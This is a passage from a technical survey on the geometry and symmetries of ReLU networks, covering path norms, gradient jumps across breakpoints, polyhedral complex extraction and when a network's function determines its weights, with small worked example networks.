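3. Add up the outputs.

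No sum inside the modified network can be negative, so the ReLUs change nothing and every path contributes the absolute value of its product. For A, neuron 1 gives 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 and neuron 2 gives 1. The output is 2·12 + 1·1 = 25, which equals 6 + 8 + 10 + 1. Each layer combines the contributions of all the paths that reach a neuron before passing them on, so the amount of computation grows with the number of weights, not the number of paths. For the Euclidean norm of Φ, step 1 uses the squares of the weights, and the norm is the square root of the output. Max-pooling units, which normally pass on only the largest of their inputs, must be changed to add their inputs, or the pass leaves out some of the paths.

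Permutation does not affect a path norm, because it only changes the order of the terms. The L¹ path norm also limits how steep the function can be. If no input coordinate changes by more than δ, the absolute changes in the outputs add up to at most δ times this norm. For A the limit is 25 per unit of δ, while the actual change reaches 14 per unit in the steepest region, where f = 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 10. The limit is loose because it counts the bias paths and ignores cancellation between positive and negative products.

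This looseness is enormous in large networks. Gonon and colleagues derived a bound on the gap between training and test error that is proportional to the path norm, and evaluated it for networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For ResNet-18, the bound would be informative if the path norm were at most about 10, but the trained network had a norm of 1.3 × 10³⁰. Nineteen rounds of pruning weights and retraining reduced it to about 10¹⁷. The bound is so loose partly because it treats all the paths as on at once. Still, the path norm is never larger than another common measure, the product of the layers' separate norms, which can be arbitrarily large even when the path norm is zero.

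### Bounding the effect of a change in the weights

Path products can also limit how far two networks' outputs differ. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, prove that

‖f(x) − f′(x)‖₁ ≤ max(‖x‖∞, 1)·‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁

for networks f and f′ with weights θ and θ′, provided that no weight or bias is positive in one and negative in the other. Here ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values and ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the input coordinates. Raising the output weight of neuron 1 in A from 2 to 2.1 moves Φ by 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.2. At (1, 1) the output can therefore change by at most 1.2, and it actually changes by 0.2.

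A bound based on distances between raw weights lacks this invariance, because rescaling one neuron can make the distance arbitrarily large without changing Φ or the function.

The proof moves the weights from θ to θ′ along geometric curves, so a weight that goes from 2 to 8 passes through 4 at the halfway point. Every path product then either only rises or only falls. At a given input, neurons switch on or off only finitely many times along the way. Between switches the output is linear in Φ, so it changes by at most max(‖x‖∞, 1) times the change in Φ. Since each product moves in only one direction, the changes in Φ over all the intervals add up to exactly the distance between its values at θ and θ′.

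The argument fails when a weight changes sign, because the weight has to pass through zero. The networks max(0, x) and −max(0, −x) both have the single path product 1, but they differ at every non-zero input. If both weights of the first network move steadily from 1 to −1, their product falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1, so it moves a total of 2 although the distance between its start and end values is zero.

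Computing the distance between two path-liftings is usually harder than computing a norm. But if no weight flips sign or grows in size, the distance is the difference between the two path norms, which takes two forward passes to compute. Setting weights to zero or rounding them towards zero meets this condition.

### A pruning test

Pruning sets some weights to zero to make a network smaller. The usual method removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, and rescaling can change which weights are smallest. In A, the two smallest non-zero weights both belong to neuron 2, and removing them leaves 2·max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5). In A′, the two smallest are the incoming weight 0.5 of neuron 2 and the output weight 1 of neuron 1, and removing them makes the output zero everywhere.

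Gonon and colleagues instead score each weight by summing the absolute values of the path products that include it, then remove the weights with the lowest scores. In both A and A′, the two lowest non-zero scores are 1, for the weights of neuron 2, while the output weight of neuron 1 scores 24. The sum of the removed weights' scores also limits how much the output can change, through the bound above. One forward and backward pass through the path norm gives all the scores, which took 32 milliseconds for ResNet-18.

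To test the method, they trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet, pruned it in one step, reset the remaining weights to the values they had after five epochs (passes through the training data) and trained it again. In some runs, before pruning, they rescaled the trained network's channels by factors chosen at random from 1, 128 and 4,096. The unpruned network had a test accuracy of 67.7%.

| Share of weights removed | Path scores, with or without rescaling | Weight size, no rescaling | Weight size, after rescaling |
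|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.6% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| 20% | 68.8% | 69.0% | 68.7% |
| 40% | 68.6% | 68.8% | 63.1% |
| 60% | 67.9% | 68.2% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 66.0% | 66.5% | 15.8% |

On the network as trained, path scores did slightly worse than weight size at every level of pruning. They did better only after a deliberate and rather extreme rescaling, and normalising the neurons before pruning by weight size would also remove the effect of that rescaling. So the experiment is better evidence that pruning by weight size depends on scale than that path scores choose better weights.

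### Training and the path kernel

Ordinary gradient descent is sensitive to rescaling, so two sets of weights that start with the same function can train differently. *Path-SGD* (2015) measures the size of each training step by how much it changes the path products. Finding the best step exactly is hard, so the method updates each weight as if the others were fixed, and the result is still invariant under rescaling. Meng and colleagues train an independent set of path products directly, converting them back to weights after each step.

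Lebeurrier and colleagues keep ordinary gradient descent and choose a better scale for the starting weights. Their method, PathCond, uses the fact that rescaling a network leaves Φ unchanged but changes how fast Φ responds to the weights. For example, the product 6 is 3·2 in A, so it grows by 2 for each unit added to the incoming weight, while in A′ it is 6·1 and grows by 1.

The path kernel P collects these rates. If ∂Φ is the matrix of derivatives of the path products with respect to the weights, then P = ∂Φ·∂Φᵀ. When gradient descent takes very small steps, the chain rule gives

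dΦ/dt = −P·∇ℓ(Φ),

where ℓ is the loss written as a function of Φ, which is possible as long as the signs stay fixed. If P were the identity matrix, the path products would move straight down the gradient of ℓ. Otherwise P stretches some directions more than others. For the three paths through neuron 1, the eigenvalues of P are 4, 4 and 54 in A, and 1, 1 and 201 in A′. The ratio of the largest to the smallest is 13.5 in one and 201 in the other, for the same function and the same path products.

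PathCond looks for the scale factors that bring P closest to a multiple of the identity. P has a row for every path, so the method works with the smaller matrix G = ∂Φᵀ·∂Φ, which has a row for every parameter and the same non-zero eigenvalues. The measure of closeness is based on determinants, so the search needs only the diagonal of G, which one backward pass computes. The search is then a convex problem with one unknown per hidden neuron, and updating the neurons in turn usually solves it in fewer than ten rounds. In practice, G always has zero eigenvalues, because rescaling a neuron leaves Φ unchanged. The derivation is simplest without them, so Lebeurrier and colleagues adopt the formula as a practical criterion.

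They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, rescaling the weights once before training. Fully connected networks with hidden layers of 500 neurons reached 99% training accuracy up to 1.5 times faster than with the standard initial weights. The speedup was largest with three hidden layers and smaller in deeper networks. A convolutional network reached a best test accuracy of 80% with the rescaling, compared with 77% for both the standard initial weights and an earlier method that rescales the weights after every step to reduce their norm. The rescaling took 22% to 103% as long as one training epoch.

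The benefit of PathCond depends on the architecture and the starting weights. If the layers are wide and equal in size and the weights start at the usual scale, the diagonal of G is already almost constant, so PathCond has little to correct. Uneven layer widths or unusually small starting weights make the diagonal entries vary more. On networks that compress and reconstruct images of digits, PathCond lowered the final training loss in every case, and the effect was larger when stronger compression made the widths more uneven. Higher learning rates reduced the advantage on CIFAR-10. All these tests used plain stochastic gradient descent, and Lebeurrier and colleagues leave transformers and adaptive optimisers such as Adam to future work.

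## Breakpoints and gradient jumps: a description taken from the function alone

Normalised weights and path products are computed from the weights, so a hidden symmetry can change them without changing the function. A description taken from the function itself avoids this. The graph of a piecewise affine function consists of flat pieces that meet along creases. To specify the function, it is enough to record where the creases are, how much the gradient changes across each one, and the affine map on a single piece.

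### The gradient jump

The creases in the graph lie over the function's breakpoints, the inputs around which it is not affine. With two inputs, the breakpoints form lines, half-lines and segments. With d inputs, they form flat pieces of dimension d − 1, called facets.

Suppose a facet σ separates two regions P and Q, with f(x) = A_P x + b_P on P and f(x) = A_Q x + b_Q on Q. Let e be the vector of length one that is perpendicular to σ and points into P. The gradient jump is

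c(σ) = (A_P − A_Q)e.

The jump is the slope in direction e on the P side minus the slope in the same direction on the Q side. Exchanging P and Q doesn't change the jump, because A_P − A_Q and e both change sign. If the network has several outputs, the jump is a vector with one entry per output.

Network A has breakpoints on two lines, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 1 and x₂ = 0. On the first line where x₂ > 0, the slopes are (6, 7) on the side where neuron 1 is on and (0, −1) on the other side. The difference is (6, 8), and its dot product with e = (0.6, 0.8) gives a jump of 10. Where x₂ < 0, the slopes are (6, 8) and (0, 0), so the jump is again 10. On the line x₂ = 0, the jump is −1 everywhere.

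Measuring a jump does not require access to the weights. At a point x inside a facet, and for any step δ small enough to stay within the two neighbouring regions,

f(x + δe) + f(x − δe) − 2f(x) = δ·c(σ).

The point (1, 0.5) is on A's first line, and f = −0.5 there. After a step of 0.1 along e, f is 0.42, and after a step of 0.1 backwards, it is −0.42. The left side is 0.42 − 0.42 + 1 = 1, which is the step size 0.1 times the jump of 10.

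*Decomposition Polyhedra of Piecewise Linear Functions* (Brandenburg, Grillo and Hertrich, 2024) uses this identity to interpret the sign of the jump for functions with one output. A positive jump is a convex crease, like the bottom of a valley, and a negative jump is a concave crease, like a ridge. The function is convex exactly when no jump is negative. Network A has one jump of each sign, so it is neither convex nor concave.

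### Why the jumps determine the function

A standard theorem of tropical geometry, a field that studies piecewise linear objects, states that the breakpoints and their jumps determine a continuous piecewise affine function up to the addition of one affine map. The proof relies on continuity. The maps on P and Q agree on σ, so their difference is an affine function that is zero on σ. Such a function must be a multiple of the signed distance from the hyperplane through σ, and the multiple is c(σ). Crossing from Q into P therefore adds

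c(σ) · (signed distance from σ, positive on the P side)

to the map. Starting from the map on one region, one can reach every other region by crossing facets and adding these terms.

Where both of A's neurons are off, the map is zero. Crossing the first line adds 10(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 1) = 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 10. Crossing x₂ = 0 from below then adds −x₂, which gives 6x₁ + 7x₂ − 10. These are the maps A computes in those regions.

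The starting map is the only freedom left. If two functions have the same breakpoints and jumps, their difference has no jumps at all, so it is a single affine map. For example, turning neuron 1 of A around without changing its output weight gives

2·max(0, −3x₁ − 4x₂ + 5) − max(0, x₂).

This function has the same two lines as A, with the same gradient jumps across them, but subtracting it from A leaves 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 10 at every input. Recording the map on one region distinguishes the two functions.

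Not every choice of jumps belongs to a function, because different routes to the same region must give the same affine map there. With two inputs, this means that wherever creases meet at a point, the unit vectors pointing away from it along each crease, each multiplied by the jump across that crease, must sum to zero. Brandenburg and colleagues also prove the converse, that any jumps satisfying this balancing condition, or its equivalent in higher dimensions, belong to some piecewise affine function.

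One of their examples is the median of 0, x₁ and x₂. Its breakpoints are six half-lines from the origin:

| Half-line | Direction | Jump | Jump × direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = x₂ > 0 | (1, 1)/√2 | −√2 | (−1, −1) |
| x₁ = x₂ < 0 | (−1, −1)/√2 | √2 | (−1, −1) |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ > 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ < 0 | (0, −1) | −1 | (0, 1) |
| x₂ = 0, x₁ > 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| x₂ = 0, x₁ < 0 | (−1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) |

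The last column adds up to zero. On each of the three lines, the jump changes sign at the origin.

### One hidden layer: the hyperplane representation

In a network with one hidden layer, a jump can't change along a line like this. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, show that the jump is the same all along each breakpoint hyperplane, and equals

the sum of (length of incoming weights) × (outgoing weight)

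over the neurons that switch on or off there. For neuron 1 of A this is 5·2 = 10, and for neuron 2 it is 1·(−1) = −1. No network with a single hidden layer can therefore compute the median exactly, however wide it is.

Because the jumps are constant, a short list is enough to describe the function. The hyperplane representation of Gegenfurtner and colleagues consists of the breakpoint hyperplanes, one jump for each, and the affine map on one chosen region. It can be computed from the weights in four steps:

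1. Normalise each neuron's incoming weights to length one and adjust its outgoing weights to match.
2. Group the neurons that share a hyperplane, including any that face in opposite directions.
3. Add up the outgoing weights in each group to get the jump, and drop the hyperplane if the sum is zero.
4. Work out the affine map at one input that lies on none of the hyperplanes.

For A, the result is the line 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 1 with jump 10, the line x₂ = 0 with jump −1, and the zero map where both neurons are off. A′ gives the same result. The hyperplanes form a set, so the order of the neurons does not matter.

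Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that two networks with one hidden layer compute the same function exactly when they have the same hyperplane representation. The representation is therefore complete, and it is invariant under every change of weights that preserves the function, including hidden symmetries. In the example of Petzka and colleagues, the six neurons that cancel to zero have six sets of normalised weights, but their jumps cancel in pairs, so the representation has no hyperplanes and its affine map is zero. The two neurons in max(0, x − t) − max(0, t − x) + t have jumps 1 and −1 at x = t, which also cancel. The representation is therefore just the affine map x for every t, although the path products grow with t.

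Networks with the same path products can also have different jumps. Reversing the signs of all the weights of neuron 1 in A leaves the path products unchanged but changes the jump from 10 to −10, because the length of the incoming weight vector stays at 5 while the outgoing weight changes sign.

For A, the hyperplane representation contains nine numbers: two for each line, one for each jump and three for the affine map. The function has only seven degrees of freedom, because two neurons cannot produce an arbitrary slope as well as two creases. Once the lines and jumps are fixed, the slope on the chosen region can take only four values, one for each choice of the directions in which the neurons face, and any other slope would require more neurons.

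Gegenfurtner and colleagues state the lemma for inputs whose coordinates are all non-negative, because a hidden layer passes only such values to the next layer. The same argument works on the whole space, but the representation can differ. On the quadrant where x₁ and x₂ are both non-negative, neuron 2 of A never switches off in the interior, so only one line remains, with jump 10. The map on the side near the origin is −x₂.

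A hyperplane can disappear suddenly when the weights change, but the size of its gradient jump shows how little the function changes. In the earlier example, a tiny change to neuron 2 cut the number of regions from four to two, but the jump that vanished was only −0.001.

### Bent hyperplanes in deeper networks

A neuron in a later layer switches where its sum is zero, and that sum is only piecewise affine in the network's inputs. The neuron's boundary, called a bent hyperplane, is flat within each region that the earlier layers create but can change direction at the borders between regions. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, point out that a bent hyperplane, unlike an ordinary one, can be disconnected. In one of their examples, it closes into a ring.

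The second-layer neuron used earlier to explain normalisation, which A's two hidden neurons feed with weights (2, −1) and bias −2, has such a boundary. Call it neuron 3, give it output weight 1, and call the whole network B:

g(x) = max(0, 2·max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5) − max(0, x₂) − 2).

The boundary of neuron 3 is the pair of half-lines found earlier, which meet at (2, 0).

Grillo and Montúfar derive a formula for the jump in a deep network. Suppose a facet σ belongs to the boundary of neuron i in layer k of a network with m hidden layers, and to no other neuron's boundary. Near σ, all the other neurons keep their states. Write Dⱼ for the diagonal matrix that has a 1 for each neuron of layer j that is on and a 0 for each one that is off, and define

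u = row i of WₖDₖ₋₁Wₖ₋₁ ⋯ D₁W₁,

v = column i of Wₘ₊₁DₘWₘ ⋯ Dₖ₊₁Wₖ₊₁.

The row u is the gradient of the neuron's sum with respect to the inputs. The column v is the change in the network's output for each unit added to the neuron's output. When neuron i switches on, the slope matrix of the whole network changes by v·u. Since σ is perpendicular to u, the unit normal is u divided by its length, and so

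c(σ) = ‖u‖·v.

Rescaling the neuron by a factor multiplies u and divides v by that factor, which leaves the jump unchanged. For network B, the formula gives:

| Facets | Neuron | ‖u‖ | v | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, both halves | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ = 0, where x₁ < 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ = 0, where x₁ > 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 6x₁ + 7x₂ = 12, where x₂ > 0 | 3 | √85 | 1 | 9.22 |
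| 6x₁ + 8x₂ = 12, where x₂ < 0 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Neuron 3 has two different jumps because neuron 2 is on along one half of neuron 3's boundary and off along the other. The description of a deep network therefore needs a jump for each facet, while one hidden layer requires only one jump per hyperplane. The three creases that meet at (2, 0) satisfy the balancing condition, since multiplying each crease's jump by its direction gives (−7, 6), (8, −6) and (−1, 0), which add up to zero.

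### How a later layer hides a bend

The first two rows of the table have a jump of zero. Neurons 1 and 2 switch there, but neuron 3 is off, so their switching doesn't affect the output. In B, neuron 3 hides the whole boundary of neuron 1 and part of the boundary of neuron 2.

The literature therefore distinguishes two ways of dividing the input space. The canonical polyhedral complex, which Grigsby and Lindsey introduced in 2022, records every place where a neuron switches. To build it, one cuts the input space along the boundaries of the first layer, then cuts each resulting cell along the boundaries of the second layer, and so on. The breakpoint complex keeps only the facets with a non-zero jump. For B, the canonical complex has six cells, while the breakpoint complex consists of three half-lines that separate three linear regions.

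The canonical complex depends on the weights, so despite its name it is not a canonical form. For example, changing the bias of neuron 1 in B from −5 to −5.5 and the bias of neuron 3 from −2 to −1 leaves the function the same. Where neurons 1 and 3 are both on, the two changes cancel, since 2·(−5.5) − 1 = 2·(−5) − 2, and elsewhere the output is still zero. But the boundary of neuron 1 moves from 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5 to 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5.5, so comparing the canonical complexes would show a difference between two networks that compute the same function.

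Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a condition on the weights under which this happens. A second-layer neuron hides the boundary of first-layer neuron j if its weight from j is positive, its weights from all other first-layer neurons are zero or negative, and its bias is zero or negative. Neuron j outputs zero on that boundary, and no other term in the second-layer neuron's input sum can be positive. The bend disappears from the function if every second-layer neuron meets this condition. Neuron 3, with weights (2, −1) and bias −2, meets it for neuron 1.

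Grillo and Montúfar prove that, for generic weights, a bend is invisible only where all the neurons of some later layer are off. If every layer after the first has at least one neuron on at every input, then every bend is visible in the function, and the cells of the canonical complex are exactly the linear regions. The boundaries of the last hidden layer are always visible for generic weights, because no hidden layer follows it.

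The set of breakpoints depends only on the function, but the way the breakpoint complex divides it into facets can depend on the weights. For example, the breakpoints of max(0, x₁) + x₂ form the line x₁ = 0. If a network computes the term x₂ as max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂), the invisible boundary x₂ = 0 cuts this line at (0, 0). If it uses max(0, x₂ − 1) − max(0, 1 − x₂) + 1 instead, the cut is at (0, 1). Grillo and Montúfar prove that this cannot happen with generic weights. With such weights, at least three facets meet wherever facets end against each other, as at (2, 0) in B, so the function determines the division. The breakpoint complex with its jumps then depends only on the function, and attempts to recover the weights start from it.

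### Extracting the complex

The theorem guarantees that the breakpoints, the jumps and one affine map determine a deep network's function, but writing down this description requires finding all the facets. Stargalla and colleagues list several algorithms for enumerating the regions. Many start from one region and step to its neighbours, while others cut cells layer by layer.

Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, observed that cutting whole regions repeats a lot of work. With D inputs, up to 2ᴰ⁻¹ regions share an edge, so a method that treats each region separately can compute the same new corner 128 times when D = 8. His method stores only corners and edges. It starts with a box and adds the neurons one at a time, layer by layer:

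1. Evaluate the network at every corner found so far.
2. Note the sign of the new neuron's sum at each corner.
3. Find the edges whose ends have opposite signs.
4. Place a new corner on each of these edges where the sum is zero, and split the edge there.
5. Join two new corners with an edge if they lie on the same two-dimensional face.

Step 4 needs only linear interpolation, because the neuron's sum is affine along every existing edge. Step 5 uses sign vectors, which record whether each neuron's sum is positive, negative or zero on a given corner or edge. Replacing a zero with a plus or a minus gives the sign vector of a neighbouring cell one dimension higher, and the method uses this to find the faces around each split edge. Every face that the new boundary cuts appears exactly twice, so the method pairs the two corresponding corners. Repeating the replacement rebuilds the higher-dimensional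 cells, up to and including the regions.

We can apply this to A on the square where both inputs lie between −3 and 3. Neuron 1's sum is −26 at (−3, −3), −8 at (3, −3), −2 at (−3, 3) and 16 at (3, 3). The sum changes sign on the right and top edges, so we add corners where it is zero, at (3, −1) and (−7/3, 3), and join them with a new edge. Neuron 2 then splits the left edge at (−3, 0), the right side at (3, 0) and the new edge at (5/3, 0). Joining these points gives four cells, with nine corners and twelve edges in total.

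Berzins tested four-layer networks with widths of 10, 20 and 40 and one to ten inputs. On one consumer graphics card, the method handled millions of cells in seconds. With two inputs, it was on average 20 times as fast as SplineCam, an earlier program that subdivides regions. The running time grows almost in proportion to the number of corners, but their number grows so fast with the input dimension that Berzins considers the method impractical above eight inputs, even for small networks. He also cites Serra and colleagues, who took tens of hours on a server to count the regions of a digit classifier with 784 inputs and only 22 hidden neurons. They found on the order of ten million.

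The method extracts the canonical complex because it follows the boundary of every neuron. Getting the breakpoint complex also requires computing the gradient jump across each facet and discarding the facets where the jump is zero. The method assumes generic weights, which excludes networks where more than D boundaries meet at one point.

That assumption fails in an application from control engineering. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) use ReLU networks to prove that a system, such as a pendulum with a controller, returns to its resting state. The network must be zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every path the system can take. The last condition is much easier to check cell by cell because the network's gradient is constant on each cell. But many cell boundaries must meet at the resting state, so the weights are not generic.

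Yarbrough and colleagues' algorithm moves from cell to cell across facets. To cross a facet, it reverses the signs of all the neurons that share that boundary, then looks for the largest ball that fits inside the proposed cell. If the ball's radius is zero, the cell does not exist. Each cell of one layer lies inside exactly one cell of the previous layer, so separate processors can work on different cells without coordinating. They report that the algorithm enumerates a network's cells over 150 times as fast as competing tools. It also produces the inequalities that define each cell, which their stability checks need, whereas edge subdivision produces corners. The computation needed to construct a cell still depends on dimension: in the worst case, with p inputs and m boundaries, it grows like m raised to the power p/2, with the exponent rounded down.

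### How the cells fit together

Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all weights, a cell in the canonical complex of a network with d inputs has at most 2d neighbours on average, whatever the network's width and depth. Each facet separates two cells, so the average number of neighbours is twice the number of facets divided by the number of cells. They prove the bound by removing the neurons one at a time, starting from the last layer, and counting how many cells and facets disappear at each step. In network B, seven facets separate six cells, so the average is 2.33, below the limit of 4.

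The result also limits the length of the description, since there can be at most d facets, and so d jumps, per cell. The number of cells is the real obstacle. Gaines and Bi enumerated every cell of small networks that they had trained on artificial data. With 16 neurons in each hidden layer, the averages were:

| Hidden layers | Cells, 4 inputs | Neighbours per cell | Cells, 5 inputs | Neighbours per cell |
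|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 7.32 | 6,885 | 9.02 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 7.72 | 269,000 | 9.61 |
| 3 | 223,000 | 7.82 | 1.78 million | 9.78 |
| 4 | 624,000 | 7.85 | 5.03 million | 9.80 |

The largest of these networks has 912 weights and biases in its hidden layers, but its complex has about 25 million facets. So for deep networks, a complete list of facets and jumps is far longer than the list of weights it replaces.

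Although there are so many cells, it takes few steps to get from one to another. Gaines and Bi prove that for l hidden layers of at most m neurons, the number of facets one has to cross between any two cells is at most of order mˡ, regardless of the number of inputs. With four layers of 16 neurons, this bound is in the tens of thousands, but the cells farthest apart were only about 76 crossings apart with four inputs and about 71 with five.

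Gaines and Bi also looked at networks trained on real data. For a digit classifier, they enumerated every cell of the last three layers, which had eight neurons each and received five numbers from the earlier layers. For a network that predicts Californian house prices from eight inputs, and for part of an image classifier with ten inputs, they stopped the search after eight million cells. In all three cases, cells that contained training data tended to have more than 2d neighbours, although the average over all cells cannot exceed 2d. Gaines and Bi have no full explanation for this. The comparison is less certain for the two incomplete searches, because the search spreads outwards from one starting cell and the first eight million cells may not be typical of the rest.

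## When the function determines the weights

For a deep network, a list of normalised and ordered weights is far shorter than the complete list of breakpoints and jumps. It would be the better description if each function had only one such list. Weights are identifiable if any other weights that give the same function in the same architecture differ from them only by permutation and rescaling. If the fiber contains any other weights, the network has a hidden symmetry.

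### Two normal forms for one function

Network C has two inputs and three hidden neurons:

h(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂).

Reversing the signs of all the incoming weights gives C′:

h′(x) = max(0, −x₁) + max(0, −x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂).

The two functions are equal. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, subtracting C′ from C leaves x₁ + x₂ + (−x₁ − x₂), which is zero for every input. At (1, 1), for example, C computes 1 + 1 + 0 and C′ computes 0 + 0 + 2.

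Permutation and rescaling cannot turn C into C′, because a positive factor never reverses a neuron's direction. The normalised incoming weights are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.71, −0.71) in C and their negatives in C′, so no neuron in C matches one in C′. At almost every input, the neurons that are on in C are the ones that are off in C′. The path products also have opposite signs. Only the hyperplane representation is the same for both networks. It consists of the lines x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 0, with jumps 1, 1 and √2, and the map x₁ + x₂ where both inputs are positive.

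### Exact conditions for one hidden layer

Petzka and colleagues classified the symmetries of networks with one hidden layer in 2020. Their main result, as Gegenfurtner and colleagues summarise it, is that only permutation and rescaling preserve the function for generic weights. The restriction to generic weights is necessary. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* states in passing that no network with one hidden layer has hidden symmetries, but C is a counterexample.

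The three lines of C meet at a single point, so one might hope that lines in general position are enough. They are not. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives the example

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) + max(0, −x₁ − 1) + max(0, −x₂ − 1) − 6,

whose three lines form a triangle. The three arguments add up to −4, so reversing all the neurons changes the output only by a constant, and an output bias of −10 instead of −6 makes up for it. The example contradicts a lemma in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* that was meant to rule out hidden symmetries. The networks in that paper have no output bias to absorb the constant, but a fourth neuron can do the same job. For example, the arguments x₁, x₂, 1 − 2x₁ − 3x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 add up to zero, and no three of their lines meet at one point.

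Ramakrishnan proves that the weights of a network with one hidden layer and one output are identifiable under three conditions. Neuron i has incoming weights aᵢ, bias bᵢ and outgoing weight vᵢ.

1. No vᵢ is zero.
2. No two of the vectors (aᵢ, bᵢ) are multiples of each other, so no two neurons share a hyperplane.
3. The sum β₁v₁a₁ + … + βₙvₙaₙ is never zero when each βᵢ is −1, 0 or 1, unless every βᵢ is 0.

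The entries of vᵢaᵢ are the path products from the inputs through neuron i. In network A these vectors are (6, 8) and (0, −1), and no combination of them gives zero, so A is identifiable. In network C they are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), which sum to zero.

The third condition is stricter than necessary. When each neuron has its own breakpoint hyperplane, the function determines the hyperplane and its jump, leaving only the neuron's direction undetermined. Reversing neuron i subtracts vᵢ(aᵢ·x + bᵢ) from the output. The output bias can absorb any constant, so a group of neurons can change direction together without changing the function exactly when their vectors vᵢaᵢ add up to zero. The condition therefore doesn't need the factor −1. For example, max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) fails the third condition with factors 1 and −1, but its weights are identifiable.

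Ramakrishnan also classifies the networks that fail the conditions. Some have an obvious redundancy. A neuron with outgoing weight zero can have any incoming weights, the combined output weight of neurons with the same boundary and direction can be divided among them in any way, and the output bias can absorb the contribution of a neuron with constant output. Every other hidden symmetry comes from max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, applied to neurons whose contributions cancel as in C. With several outputs, two networks are equivalent when they pass this test for each output separately.

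Any choice of weights that fails any of the three conditions satisfies one of finitely many polynomial equations, so these choices have zero volume. Almost all weights with one hidden layer are therefore identifiable. Hidden symmetries can occupy a positive volume of the weights only when there are at least two hidden layers, which corrects another remark in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks*, that they do so in every architecture with at least one.

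Identifiable weights can still be an unstable description of a function, because very different weights can give nearly the same outputs. For example, the weights of C become identifiable if its third neuron becomes max(0, −1.001x₁ − x₂). Reversing all three neurons then turns every normalised neuron into its opposite, but changes the output by 0.001x₁, which is tiny for inputs of moderate size.

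### Reading deeper weights from the bends

Breakpoints give more information about a deep network, because a later neuron's boundary can bend where it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary, while the earlier boundary stays straight there. Grillo and Montúfar record this in a dependency graph, with an arrow from each boundary to every boundary that bends where they cross. All generic weights for the same function give the same graph.

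The bend also contains information about the weight between the two neurons. In network B, the gradient of neuron 3's sum changes from (6, 8) below the line x₂ = 0 to (6, 7) above it. The change, (0, −1), equals neuron 3's weight on neuron 2 (−1) times neuron 2's incoming weights, (0, 1).

Rolnick and Kording (2020) developed this idea into a reconstruction method in *Reverse-engineering deep ReLU networks*. As Grillo and Montúfar restate it, the method requires that, in some region of the inputs, every neuron's boundary crosses the boundary of every neuron in the next layer and every bend is visible in the function. B fails both conditions because neuron 1's boundary never meets neuron 3's and does not appear in the function.

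Under these conditions, the function determines every hidden layer except the last, up to permutation and rescaling. It does not determine the direction of any neuron in the last hidden layer, because no later boundary bends along that neuron's boundary. Network C has this ambiguity. Grillo and Montúfar's definition of generic weights excludes it by ruling out the cancellations it requires.

The reconstruction shows only that the weights are unique among those that meet the same conditions, and another set of weights for the same function might not meet them. Two other results concern architectures whose widths never increase from one layer to the next. Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved that some of these networks have weights that are unique among generic weights. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023) gave conditions under which two such networks with the same function must have equivalent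 weights, and these also cover some examples that Phuong and Lampert's result does not. The main existence and reconstruction results compare as follows:

| Work | Architectures | The weights are unique among |
|---|---|---|
| Rolnick and Kording | any, if the weights meet both geometric conditions | weights that also meet them, apart from directions in the last hidden layer |
| Phuong and Lampert | widths never increase; input and hidden widths at least two | generic weights |
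| *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* | hidden layers at least as wide as the input | weights that meet the geometric conditions |
| Grillo and Montúfar | input and hidden widths at least two | all weights |

The third row gives Grillo and Montúfar's reading of that paper, which itself claims uniqueness among all weights. They also point out a gap in its proof. The proof ensures that the boundaries cross, but a later layer can be off near a crossing, in which case the crossing does not affect the function.

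### Most architectures, not most weights

Grillo and Montúfar prove that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a non-empty open set of identifiable weights. "Open" means that weights close enough to a member of the set also belong to it, so the set has positive volume.

They build such a network one layer at a time. The boundaries of each layer run almost parallel through a chosen region without meeting there, and the boundaries of the next layer cross all of them. They choose the neurons' directions so that every layer has at least one neuron on throughout the starting region, which ensures that bends from earlier layers still appear in the network's function. This construction establishes uniqueness among generic weights. A dimension count extends the result to all weights, since non-generic weights can realise only a thin subset of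 the architecture's functions.

The theorem covers most architectures, but it does not show that most weights in any of them are identifiable. Grillo and Montúfar leave open how large the identifiable set is. They also exclude architectures with a layer of width one, and conjecture that some of these have no identifiable weights.

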